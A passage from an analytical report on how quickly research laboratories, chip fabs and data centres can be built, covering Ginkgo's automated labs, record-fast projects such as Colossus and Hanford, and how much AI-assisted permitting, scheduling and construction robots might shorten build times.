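Small systems in existing buildings took about six months to two years, while the one that needs a new building will take about four years, counting only from the contract. The shortest time, for AMP2, is probably an underestimate because Ginkgo and PNNL designed the system together before they announced the order.

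### Zymergen and Ginkgo

Funding and automation have not always been enough to make a laboratory commercially successful. Zymergen, a Californian company, used automation to engineer microbes that would make new materials, starting with a clear film for folding phone screens. It raised about $500 million in its initial public offering in April 2021. That August it told investors to expect no product sales that year, its chief executive left, and its shares lost most of their value. Customers had technical problems with the film, and the market looked smaller than the company had forecast. US regulators later accused it of misleading investors about its sales prospects.

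Zymergen failed because it had nothing to sell, and Ginkgo bought it in 2022 for a small fraction of its peak value. Zymergen's automation evidently worked well enough to keep, since Nebula's carts are developed from its design.

Ginkgo had expanded to serve young biotechnology companies, many of which ran short of money after 2021. Ginkgo Bioworks (2024) announced that it would leave several buildings in Massachusetts and Europe. Its revenue from engineering cells fell 24 percent in 2025, to $133 million, mostly because one-off accounting gains had raised revenue the year before. Without those gains, the fall was 3 percent, according to Ginkgo Bioworks (2026). The decline in 2026 was more serious. Second-quarter revenue was $20 million, about half that of a year earlier, as Ginkgo dropped more of its older projects. By June, the company had accumulated losses of about $6.3 billion. Revenue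 rose to $28 million in the third quarter.

### What held growth back?

Construction is holding up M2PC, but it can't explain why the commercial laboratories grew so slowly. Ginkgo has more space than it can use. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $14 million, net of sublease income, on leased buildings it didn't occupy. At that rate, a year's spending would exceed the value of the M2PC contract. Cloud laboratories are also compact. Carnegie Mellon planned to fit more than 200 instruments into 1,500 square metres, and Kelly estimates that Nebula takes up about a third of the space the same equipment would need in a manual laboratory.

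Connecting instruments used to be a larger obstacle. Each instrument has its own software and its own way of accepting samples, so engineers built every automated system by hand. Lilly's system took about 18 months. Standard carts seem to have shortened this work considerably, since most of it can now be done before the carts reach the laboratory. Making the protocols run reliably takes longer. In August 2026, months after launching its cloud service, Ginkgo was still adding protocols to Nebula every week and described the laboratory as in "ramp" mode.

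Kelly thinks the main obstacle was that automated laboratories could do too little. He compares older systems, known as workcells, to subway trains, which run without a driver but only between fixed stations. Companies use workcells to screen possible drugs or process medical tests, tasks that repeat one procedure thousands of times. He estimates that more than 95 percent of the $60 billion to $80 billion that drug companies spend on laboratory research each year still goes to bench work, because scientists keep changing their procedures.

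He sells the alternative, and his figures don't show that inflexible robots are the only reason. A graduate student is cheap, already knows the experiment and can start the same afternoon. Programming even a flexible robot may never be worth the effort for a protocol that a scientist will run only twice. The narrow range of protocols and the weak demand partly cause each other, because customers won't pay for a laboratory that can't run their experiment, and the laboratory can't afford to add experiments that few customers want.

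Ginkgo's recent sales support this explanation. Its most successful new service is a standard set of tests of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, which nearly every drug developer needs. Ginkgo signed 17 customers for the service in the first six weeks and 22 in the third quarter, 20 of whom were new to Ginkgo. The company claims to charge a tenth of what a large Chinese competitor does. The service depends on the kind of repetition that older workcells handled well, so its sales are weak evidence about whether scientists will send Nebula their more unusual experiments.

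A lack of paying demand explains more than any other possible cause. It fits Zymergen's collapse, Ginkgo's empty buildings and probably Strateos' retreat from its shared laboratory. Faster construction wouldn't have prevented any of these. Since late 2025, much of the new demand has come from governments. Besides the orders from PNNL and the NSF teams, Ginkgo has a subcontract worth up to $17.5 million from a federal health research agency, and the White House announced in October 2026 that Nebula would be available to a $1.5 billion research programme. Ginkgo didn't announce its first sale of a complete automated laboratory to a large drug company, Novo, until that autumn. OpenAI and other AI developers have also started paying Ginkgo to produce experimental data to train their models, though Ginkgo hasn't disclosed how much they spend.

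## How fast can large technical facilities be built when speed comes first?

Owners with an urgent purpose and plenty of money have built facilities much faster than most on record. The table shows five of the fastest documented cases. They are famous because they were fast, so they show what is possible but are weak evidence of how long a typical project takes.

| Project | Start | End | Time | What existed already |
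|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | April 2024, first work on site | September 2024, 100,000 chips online | 131 days | Factory building |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | February 2025, land clearing | October 2025, first cluster online | about 8 months | Large modern building |
| Tesla, Shanghai | January 2019, groundbreaking | December 2019, first cars | just under 12 months | Car design and production process |
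| Rubber units, West Virginia | August 1942, construction | March 1943, operation | 7 months | Known type of rubber |
| B Reactor, Hanford | June 1943, construction | September 1944, first chain reaction | 15½ months | Small experimental reactor |

### Colossus

In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI had brought 100,000 Nvidia chips online at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. He said the data centre had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* uses satellite images to date the first change on the site to April 24, which makes the build time 131 days.

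Colossus occupies a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux opened in 2012 and closed in 2020, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. Its build time therefore excludes construction of the building's shell. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates for other data centres, it allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, assuming power and cooling are ready. By that standard, xAI's fit-out was quick but not extraordinary.

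Getting power was harder. Introl says the factory had 15 megawatts, while Epoch AI estimates the computers needed 139. xAI brought in mobile gas generators instead of waiting for the utility. The grid was supplying 150 megawatts by May 2025, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, so the generators let xAI open at most eight months earlier.

xAI says it doubled Colossus in another 92 days, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports. Epoch AI doesn't record 200,000 chips until February 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000. xAI may be counting until it had installed the chips, and Epoch AI until they were running.

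For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI bought a building of about a million square feet, built in 2023. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the first cluster came online in October 2025 and that the site had reached 946 megawatts by June 2026, less than 16 months after crews started clearing land. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) dates the opening to January 2026. The site got its grid connection only around December 2026, so generating power on site saved roughly a year.

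### The dispute over the turbines

The Southern Environmental Law Center says xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines at the first Colossus without air permits. According to International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*, the turbines could emit more than 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, in Memphis, where asthma is unusually severe. xAI removed the unpermitted turbines after the center threatened in June 2025 to sue. By then, local regulators had considered or issued a permit for only 15.

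xAI used the same method for Colossus 2, putting the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that turbines on trailers needed no air permit if they stayed for less than a year. By July 2026 it had counted 69 of them. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, describes a constant drone that neighbours say keeps their children awake.

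The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over the turbines in April 2026. That October, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines did not qualify for the "mobile sources" exemption (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The case continues. Skidmore reports that xAI has agreed to remove the temporary turbines and that the regulator has upheld a permit for 41 permanent ones.

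The possible fines may not deter a company in a hurry. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If each of the 27 turbines in its complaint counted as one violation, a year of fines would come to about $1.2 billion. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, so the 495 megawatts from those turbines could support $5 billion to $6 billion of revenue a year. A court order to switch off the turbines would do more harm to the company, since xAI has said its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

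The price of the chips also makes waiting expensive. Epoch AI's cost estimates for the first two clusters at Colossus 2 come to $38 million per megawatt. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that a draft company filing gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which presumably leaves out the chips. If so, the building, cooling and power made up about 7 percent of the total, and xAI could have paid twice as much for them without greatly raising the project's cost.

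### Tesla in Shanghai

Tesla built its Shanghai factory on empty land, and residents had little time to object. The city's consultation on the factory's environmental effects opened in October 2018 and was scheduled to last ten working days, according to Wikipedia's *Gigafactory Shanghai*. The city's construction permit allowed work to begin after December 29.

Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai factory in January 2019 and aimed to make cars there by the end of the year, according to Fortune's *Why Elon Musk’s New Shanghai Gigafactory Is Crucial for Tesla* (2019). It handed the first 15 cars to employees on December 30, according to Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019). The plant was then assembling just over 1,000 cars a week, about a third of the output planned for its first phase. Project Management Institute's *Most Influential Projects 2020*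 (2020) gives a shorter time of 168 working days, but that covers only the period from permitting to the final electrical work, not the start of production.

The project cost $2 billion, and Chinese banks lent Tesla $1.4 billion. Fortune's *How Elon Musk Built a Tesla Factory in China* (2020) mentions other concessions from local authorities, and says that Tesla's factory in Nevada took twice as long to start producing batteries. Location probably explains part of that difference, as it does for the fabs that are built faster in Taiwan and Japan. But Tesla was also already making the Model 3 in volume elsewhere, as InsideEVs' *Tesla Model 3 Production To Start In China By End Of Year* notes, so it knew which machines to order and how to arrange them.

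### Hanford and synthetic rubber

During the Second World War, the United States quickly built two new industries. At Hanford, in Washington state, the chemical company DuPont built the B Reactor to make plutonium for atomic bombs. Companies also built government-owned plants to make synthetic rubber after Japan cut off almost all supplies of natural rubber.

Sources disagree about when work on the B Reactor began. The National Park Service says June 7, 1943, The Columbian dates the excavation to August 27, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2020) says October. The reactor started on September 26, 1944, but did not reach full power until February 1945.

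DuPont saved time by building before the design was complete. A pilot reactor in Tennessee started in November 1943, five months after work began at Hanford, according to the Park Service. The pilot was cooled by air, whereas the B Reactor used water, and there was no time to build another pilot. Engineers drew the blueprints just ahead of the construction crews, according to the oral-history site Voices of the Manhattan Project. This can work because a foundation depends much more on the size and weight of the building than on the details of the equipment inside. But a later discovery can force crews to tear out finished work.

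DuPont guarded against that by adding about 500 fuel tubes to the 1,500 the physicists had asked for. Soon after starting, the reactor shut down because its fuel was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. Loading fuel into the extra tubes overcame the effect. Without them, DuPont might have had to rebuild the reactor.

The government also paid for several technical routes at once. While DuPont worked on plutonium, other companies built plants to enrich uranium by different methods. If each of three routes has an independent 50 percent chance of working in time, the chance that at least one works is 87.5 percent. However, the government may pay for two plants it turns out not to need.

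The rubber programme hedged in a similar way. The government's Rubber Survey Committee recommended making more than one kind of rubber, and wanted some plants to make butadiene, a main ingredient, from grain alcohol. It advised starting the alcohol plants immediately but waiting six months to start one of the butadiene plants, so that builders would have better information when choosing its process. The alcohol route proved useful. In 1944 a plant at Institute, West Virginia, used it to make 131,000 tons of butadiene, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

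Both programmes had first claim on scarce workers and materials. The camp at Hanford eventually housed 51,000 workers. At Institute, nearly 7,000 men kept construction going around the clock, working 12 hours a day, seven days a week, and had the rubber units running seven months after starting. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) reports that national output of the main synthetic rubber rose from about 3,300 long tons by mid-1942 to 756,000 in 1945.

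Other production suffered. Field (2023), in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, argues that American manufacturing productivity fell sharply during the war, mainly because factories had to switch products suddenly, and that the rubber shortage made this worse. He adds that many people had foreseen the shortage. Even plants built in seven months came too late to prevent it, so starting earlier would have helped more than building faster.

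Hanford was expensive, and it also harmed people and the land. An officer there told the courier collecting some of the first plutonium that it had cost $350 million. The government forced farming families off the land, and contractors segregated black workers. Hanford's reactors left radioactive waste, much of it produced in the decades after the war. The cleanup began in 1989 and is still going on.

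### Why repetition saves time

At Colossus, each server holds eight chips, so the first 100,000 chips needed 12,500 servers. Lockwood reports that xAI divided the chips among four halls of 25,000. Once engineers had worked out the cooling and wiring for one hall, they could reuse the design in the other three. Suppliers could make thousands of the same part, and crews could use a spare anywhere. Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 chips were online three weeks before the rest.

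The rubber companies shared patents, and the government eventually controlled around 51 plants. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the rubber had to meet uniform specifications, and from 1943 the agency helped standardise the tests. A new plant could therefore start from another company's results and use a standard test to check its product.

Workers also get faster with practice. A common rule of thumb, Wright's law, is that the time per unit falls by a fixed fraction p each time the total number built doubles:

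T(n) = T(1) × n^log₂(1 − p)

Here T(n) is the time for the nth unit. If p is 10 percent, the second unit takes 90 percent as long as the first, the fourth 81 percent and the eighth 73 percent.

But an owner in a hurry can't wait for many buildings to teach these lessons. Suppose a funder wants eight identical laboratories, the first would take 24 months, and p is 10 percent:

| Plan | All eight finished after |
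|---|---|
| Build all eight at once | 24 months |
| Build one, then seven copies at once | 46 months |
| Build one after another | about 13 years |

Building all eight at once is much faster, but any design mistake ends up in all eight. Repeating small units within each building partly avoids this tradeoff, because a crew can apply what it learns in the first room to the next one a few weeks later.

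### A standard laboratory

Copying one room many times is less useful in a research building than in a data centre. A research building may hold fume hoods, microscopes, freezers and cell cultures, each with different needs, and its occupants may want something else five years later. A data centre has one function, and its owner usually replaces old chips with newer ones that do the same job.

Architects could still repeat the parts that most laboratories share. Every bay could have the same width, benches, power, water and data connections, and every floor could have the same plant room. It is harder to decide how much each bay should be able to do. Suppose a building has 100 bays and 30 need a fume hood that removes 1,200 cubic metres of air an hour. Those 30 hoods need 36,000 cubic metres an hour, but if every bay must be able to have one, the building needs capacity for 120,000. The owner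 could build shafts large enough for 100 hoods but buy fans for only 30, since fans are much easier to add later than shafts.

A standard building would suit laboratories that run established tests on standard machines, such as Ginkgo's Nebula, which uses ready-made carts. New sites could all measure the same reference samples before starting work, much as the rubber plants used common tests. A standard building would help much less with powerful electron microscopes, which need stiffer floors than most bays do, or with BSL-4 laboratories, because inspectors would have to check every copy.

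### What the fast projects had in common

Each of the fast projects had a sponsor that could commit billions of dollars, or the wartime equivalent, without waiting for results. Each sponsor knew what it wanted to produce, including at Hanford, although nobody had built a full-scale reactor before. The sponsors could all get scarce inputs ahead of other buyers, through government priority or by paying for speed. Each month saved was also worth a great deal to them, because of the war or expected sales.

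Research facilities rarely have these advantages. Their funding often comes a year at a time, and their purpose may be unsettled, as the Crick's was. A funder could solve both problems by committing the whole budget early and freezing the requirements. Priority with suppliers would be harder to copy because it helps some buyers at the expense of others, as it did under Operation Warp Speed.

Colossus also opened while xAI and its neighbours were still arguing over permits, whereas Boston University had to settle its disputes before it could work with dangerous pathogens. Some laboratories could start in temporary space with temporary power if they had the permits.

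## How much of the build time could AI remove?

The owners of the fastest projects had money, priority with suppliers and a clear idea of what to build. AI could help ordinary owners plan as well as those owners did, and machines it controls could do some of the construction. So far, the best evidence of time savings comes from drafting documents and from a few repetitive outdoor jobs. Nobody appears to have published a comparison showing that AI made a fab or laboratory open sooner.

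### Design and permits

Design happens almost entirely on computers, so AI should eventually speed it up a great deal. For fabs, Exyte promotes "virtual commissioning", in which engineers test a digital model, or digital twin, of the plant while they are still designing it. Semiconductor Digest quotes Herbert Blaschitz as saying "we can basically commission the fab without the fab being built". Exyte says the method will save a very large German fab millions of dollars a year in operating costs, and that it pays for itself within six months. But Exyte sells the service, and it doesn't say how many months of construction the method saved.

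*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that digital twins reduce schedule delays by about 20 percent. Because that reduction applies to the delay and not the whole build time, a project planned for 36 months that would have run 10 months late would save only 2 months out of 46.

The evidence is better for drafting permit documents. OpenAI and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested AI agents on 102 tasks taken from published environmental impact statements, in which the agents read source documents and drafted sections. The 19 experts on the project estimated that such agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15 percent of drafting time, according to OpenAI (2026). The tasks came with all the relevant documents, whereas real drafters may have to find them or commission new surveys.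 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) says that people still have to oversee the agents.

The test doesn't support OpenAI's expectation that approval times for federally reviewed projects will fall from months to weeks. If drafting took 12 of the 54 months that an average environmental impact statement needed in the 2010s, cutting drafting time by 15 percent would save less than two months.

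The largest claimed savings are in nuclear licensing. The Department of Energy (2026) reports that Everstar's AI tool wrote a 208-page section of a licence application in one day, compared with four to six weeks for a team. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) explains that this was one chapter, which an expert judged to be about as good as a first draft. The tool also had trouble distinguishing a reactor's safety limits from its normal operating range, so an expert has to check its drafts, which takes time. In a separate test, Sinha Roy and colleagues had AI draft one chapter about a hypothetical reactor. Their experts expected it to halve the work, but the test didn't measure the time saved. It used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, so newer ones would probably do better.

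Even if AI speeds up drafting, the regulator still has to review the application. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, contrasts the seven years spent on a NuScale reactor with the 18 months that a presidential order now allows. He finds that most of the interaction between the regulator and applicant consists of exchanging information. AI could shorten these exchanges by finding gaps in the application before the applicant submits it, but the 18-month limit itself was a political decision.

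Los Angeles County uses AI software, Archistar's eCheck, to compare plans for ordinary building permits with local codes before an official reviews them. *The Work Before the Work* says that municipalities using eCheck report 55 percent shorter review cycles and 81 percent fewer resubmissions. But the county introduced the software to help people rebuild after the 2025 wildfires. Slides from the county's *Rebuilding Together Workshop* (2026) say it can't yet check structural, energy, mechanical, electrical or plumbing plans, which are the difficult parts of a laboratory's design.

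AI may also give reviewers more to do. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) describes software that helps officials sort public comments on environmental reviews, and notes that the public now uses AI to write comments. If officials rely on software that misreads an objection, they may be sued. Shortening the comment period or removing a required signature would require changing the rules.

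### Scheduling and procurement

Planning software can try millions of ways to order tasks and assign crews. McKinsey and the software company ALICE Technologies, which both sell this service, say they have used it with more than 35 clients and made schedules up to 20 percent faster. For one data centre, they cut the baseline construction schedule by about 40 percent. That is a reduction in planned time, and McKinsey doesn't say when the data centre opened.

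Research on scheduling has the same gap. *CONSTRUCTA* used language models to draft schedules for fab construction and reports a 79 percent improvement in identifying which tasks depend on others. Better schedules could prevent costly mistakes, but the figure measures the quality of the plan, not the time saved in construction. *Simulation-Based Validation of an Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework for Predictive Construction Control* (2025) used a simulation of a nine-month building project near Dallas to test an AI system for managing construction.

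In procurement, AI could save time mainly by helping owners order sooner. The builder Austin Commercial (2026) says fabs stay on schedule when owners order cleanroom systems, electrical equipment and specialty tools early. If AI finishes the equipment list four months sooner, the owner can place the order four months sooner, but the supplier will still take as long as before to make the equipment.

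### Site work, installation and commissioning

Robots have made the most progress outdoors. In August 2026 Bedrock Robotics (2026) announced that its excavators were working without operators on customers' sites, including a water treatment plant in Nevada. Nothing else can start until the earthwork is finished, so faster digging could let the whole project finish earlier, but the company gives no figures for speed. Its technology chief told The Robot Report that the machines do clearing and rough cuts ahead of more detailed work.

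The numbers are better for solar farms. Teams using Maximo's robots installed almost twice as many panels per person per hour as people working without robots, according to heise online. In Louisiana, about ten robots from Built Robotics drive more than half of a solar project's steel piles, at close to 1,000 a day, according to *Robot Konstruksi Otonom Percepat Pembangunan Infrastruktur Surya Penopang Data Center AI* (2026), an Indonesian article based on Business Insider. Doing the same work by hand would take three to four times as many workers. These robots save labour, which shortens a project only if a shortage of workers was delaying it.

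Solar farms also suit robots unusually well, because the work repeats one task thousands of times in the open. In a fab or laboratory, workers must fit pipes, ducts and cables in crowded rooms, and few connections are alike. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry* says that robots for tying reinforcing steel or drilling ceilings have not reached large-scale use, while driverless pavers and rollers have done better.

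A survey in Contractor (2026) seems to show much faster adoption. The share of contractors using robots on site rose from 29 percent in 2025 to 79 percent in 2026. But 32 percent of contractors had only tested them, and such a large jump may partly reflect a change in who answered the survey. The most widely adopted robots came from Boston Dynamics, whose four-legged machines mostly carry cameras around building sites. These robots can help a manager find mistakes, but they don't install anything.

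Commissioning is harder to speed up, because staff have to test the real equipment after crews install it. AI could still prevent some delays. At the animal disease laboratory in Kansas, reviewers found 57 missing test results more than a year after construction ended. Software that checked each record as it arrived might have caught the gaps while the contractor was still on site. But it could not have fixed the leaking rooms, and inspectors would still have had to approve the result.

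### A limit on the time saved

Speeding up one phase of a project leaves the others as long as before. If the phases follow one another, the new build time is

T' = Σ tᵢ / sᵢ

where tᵢ is the length of each phase and sᵢ is how many times faster it becomes. Computer scientists know this reasoning as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program runs when only part of it improves.

According to Exyte figures reported by Tom's Hardware, an American fab takes 14 months of permitting and design, then 24 months of construction. The table treats all 14 months as office work, and the speed-ups are assumptions.

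| Speed-up | Before construction (months) | Construction (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Office work 2 times faster | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| Office work 10 times faster | 1.4 | 24 | 25.4 |
| Office work instant | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Office work 10 times faster, site work 1.5 times | 1.4 | 16 | 17.4 |
| Office work 10 times faster, site work 2 times | 1.4 | 12 | 13.4 |

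However good AI becomes at office work, the total can't fall below 24 months unless construction gets faster. Making office work instant, rather than ten times faster, would save only another six weeks. Doing site work 1.5 times as fast would save eight months.

Even the office-only rows are optimistic, because some of the first 14 months are spent waiting for agencies and neighbours. If AI can't shorten 7 of those months, speeding up the other 7 tenfold gives a total of 7 + 0.7 + 24, or about 32 months. Exyte's count also probably ends at handover, so installing the tools and starting production would add roughly six months to every row.

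Delivery times set a separate limit, because faster construction can leave a project waiting for a supplier. With a 29-month wait for a large transformer, a fab finished in 13.4 months would have no grid power for more than 15 months after that, even if the owner had ordered the transformer on the first day.

### Delay and volume

If a country starts building 100 laboratories a year and each takes 38 months, the first open after 38 months, and 100 open every year from then on. Halving the build time would open the first ones 19 months sooner, but 100 would still open each year unless the country started more.

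Build time has a larger effect when capacity has to grow in proportion to what already exists, for example because working factories pay for new ones or make their parts. Let K(t) be the capacity operating at time t. Suppose that each year owners order new capacity equal to a fraction s of what is operating, and that each order takes L years to complete. The capacity opening now comes from orders placed L years ago, so

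dK/dt = s · K(t − L)

If growth is steady, K(t) = K₀ · e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. Substituting this into both sides gives

g · e^(gt) = s · e^(g(t − L))

and dividing by e^(gt) leaves

g = s · e^(−gL)

The doubling time is ln 2 / g. A computer can find g by trial and error, since it has no simple formula. The table uses Exyte's build times for the United States (38 months) and Taiwan (19 months).

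| Yearly orders as a fraction of capacity (s) | Doubling time if L = 38 months | Doubling time if L = 19 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.9 years | 8.0 years |
| 1 | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that every project finishes, no old facility closes, and builders can keep up with the orders. Setting s to 1 is also extreme, because a country with 1,000 laboratories would have to order another 1,000 in the first year.

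Halving the build time shortens the doubling time by only a tenth when orders are small (s = 0.1), but at s = 1 it helps about as much as doubling the orders. A funder who wants more laboratories within ten years should therefore usually start by ordering more of them, and try to shorten the build time once orders are very large.

### Forethought's robot factories

The most ambitious forecasts assume that AI will increase orders while shortening the build time. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three stages. Forethought calls the piece a "rough research note" and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions.

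In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People could wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them and coordinate the whole site. Forethought estimates that better individual work would roughly double physical output, better-run organisations would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. It rounds the combined gain to tenfold.

The tripling is consistent with McKinsey's figure that 30 percent of construction workers' time is effective, since perfect organisation could then raise output slightly more than threefold. Part of the tenfold gain in output would come from extra workers, who would mostly let a country put up more buildings at once rather than finish each one faster, since only so many people fit in a room. Even without them, the remaining sixfold gain would imply building an American fab in 4 months, compared with 13 for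 Taiwan's experienced crews.

The second stage begins when robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots. Forethought estimates how quickly they could double in two ways:

- **Value of equipment.** In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 of value for every $5.4 of physical capital. At that rate, factories could replace their own value in about two years. Forethought thinks that AI management could make this two to four times faster.
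- **Cost of a robot.** An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive could do $240,000 of work, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. However, new robots need new factories, and building those in weeks instead of one or two years would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this, and for cheaper AI labour, Forethought arrives at about a year or less.

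It concludes in one place that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, and in another that doubling would take "a few years". The world's most recent doubling took six years.

Forethought treats construction time as a small correction in its first estimate, because owners in a hurry have built ambitious factories in under a year. In the growth equation, with s = 2.6 / 5.4, or about 0.48, capacity doubles in 1.4 years if there is no construction delay and in 2.5 years if factories take two years to build. Raising s by two to four times, as Forethought suggests, brings the doubling time to between 1.2 and 1.7 years with the two-year delay, and between 0.4 and 0.7 years without it. Forethought's estimate of about a year is therefore only slightly optimistic, but construction would account for more than half of the doubling time.

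Forethought expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Its data on other industries suggest that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take 3 years, the next three 1.5 years and the three after that 0.75 years. The number of robots would grow 512-fold in just over five years.

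The last three of those doublings would take three months each, which is hard to reconcile with long construction. If a factory took two years to build, capacity growing at that pace would increase 256-fold before the factory was finished. Owners would have to order new capacity at a rate of about 710 times their existing capacity per year. Growth that fast is possible only if factories also take months to build, or if robots can use buildings that already exist.

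The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that assemble things almost atom by atom. Forethought argues that small things reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. This shows that complicated objects can copy themselves quickly, but flies can reproduce without a cleanroom, and nobody has built machines that assemble things almost atom by atom.

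Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that training a leading AI model takes about three months, putting a new chip technology into production takes many months, and building a new fab takes years. Of the work that goes into improving AI, Forethought expects AI to take over chip production last, because the tasks are so varied and robotics has improved slowly. AI could then design better chips for years before it much affected how fast fabs are built, though Forethought thinks AI might also invent quicker ways to build them.

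### Can intelligence get around the limits?

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is optimistic about AI but doubts that it could transform the world in days. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, compares intelligence to the pilots of an air force, who are of little use without planes. He lists five things that could limit even a very intelligent AI:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
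- missing data
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

His example of missing data is particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligence would help much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In his view, construction time could therefore limit progress in some sciences, however clever the scientists are.

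Amodei thinks other sciences have more room to speed up. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives most of the progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, for about 25 years before anyone turned it into a tool for editing genes. If many discoveries are like this, AI could make them with existing laboratories, and new buildings would matter less. But CRISPR is an example chosen in hindsight. Someone still had to test it, and nobody knows how many ideas that looked equally good would have failed.

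He also expects the limits to weaken over time. For example, AI might find a way to use cells in a dish to learn what now takes an experiment on live animals. Better experiments can add capacity, as new buildings do, and perhaps sooner.

The economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of the essay but expects slower progress. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he writes that human imperfections and legal constraints limit progress more than Amodei allows. Boston University's ten-year wait to use its finished laboratory is some evidence for Cowen's view. Better analysis might have shortened the wait by getting the risk assessment right the first time, but residents could still have sued.

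Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that disagreements of this kind are too vague to settle. It says that people have studied how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how hard any particular thing would be to build. Epoch wants some researchers to choose a specific technology, state their assumptions about AI, estimate how long the work would take, and then vary the assumptions to see which ones matter. For an American fab, the speed-up table shows that the assumption about site work matters far more than whether AI is ten or a thousand times faster at paperwork.

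Epoch gives only one public example with explicit assumptions about AI. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and calculated that it could double within weeks. The result depends on the design being simple, so it is weak evidence about facilities that need lithography machines or containment rooms.

Epoch argues that considering a weaker AI is informative even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AIs as good as human experts could build something within a few years, more intelligent ones could too. Epoch also notes that engineers have sometimes correctly predicted what was possible decades in advance. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch admits that it chose examples of successful predictions. Such a calculation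 also shows that something is possible without showing when it will happen.

### Do past build times still apply?

All the forecasts based on past projects assume that people will keep building in roughly the same way. If AI changes who or what does the building, those forecasts could be far too long. By contrast, three other objections are that labour, materials or permits will hold construction back whatever AI can do.

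Labour is the easiest of the three to answer in the long run, because robots already dig and drive piles, and displaced office workers could retrain. In the short run, the shortage is worst among electricians and pipe fitters, whose work robots can't yet do. Bedrock Robotics says that mastering an excavator takes five years or more, so driverless excavators may relieve the shortage of operators while the shortages of electricians and pipe fitters remain.

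Forethought points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was high, and argues that innovation has historically more than made up for scarce raw materials. But it acknowledges that one kind of equipment that is slow to get cheaper could hold back everything else. Transformers and ASML's lithography machines are obvious candidates.

Governments can change permitting rules, and the United States loosened several in 2025. Forethought expects countries with strong industry and permissive regulation, such as China and the Gulf states, to play a larger part if growth comes to depend on factories. Builders could move to wherever the rules are loosest, but some of the time saved would come from exposing neighbours to pollution or danger, as people living near xAI's turbines say has already happened.

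The objection to using past build times is correct for the phases that AI changes, but not for the whole project. A forecaster can keep the recorded times for deliveries, inspections and growing cells, and shorten only the phases that AI has sped up in finished projects. The suitable reference class of past projects depends on how much of the work AI has taken over.

| Stage | Best reference class | Why it could mislead |
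|---|---|---|
| AI helps with office work | Recent projects of the same type in the same country | Permit rules may have changed since |
| AI directs human builders | Fast repeat builds, such as Taiwanese fabs | Their crews and suppliers already had years of practice |
| Robots do the building | No whole facilities; past growth of solar panels and electric cars for the number of robots | Mass-produced goods are simpler than laboratories |
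| Nanotechnology | None | Flies and bacteria are not factories |

At the end of 2026, construction is still in the first stage, apart from some earthwork and solar farms. Moving it to a faster reference class would require the kind of evidence Budzier and colleagues require before lowering an uplift, such as several AI-planned fabs that opened sooner than similar ones nearby. For the later stages, almost any comparison can lead to what Epoch calls "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps citing a different precedent.

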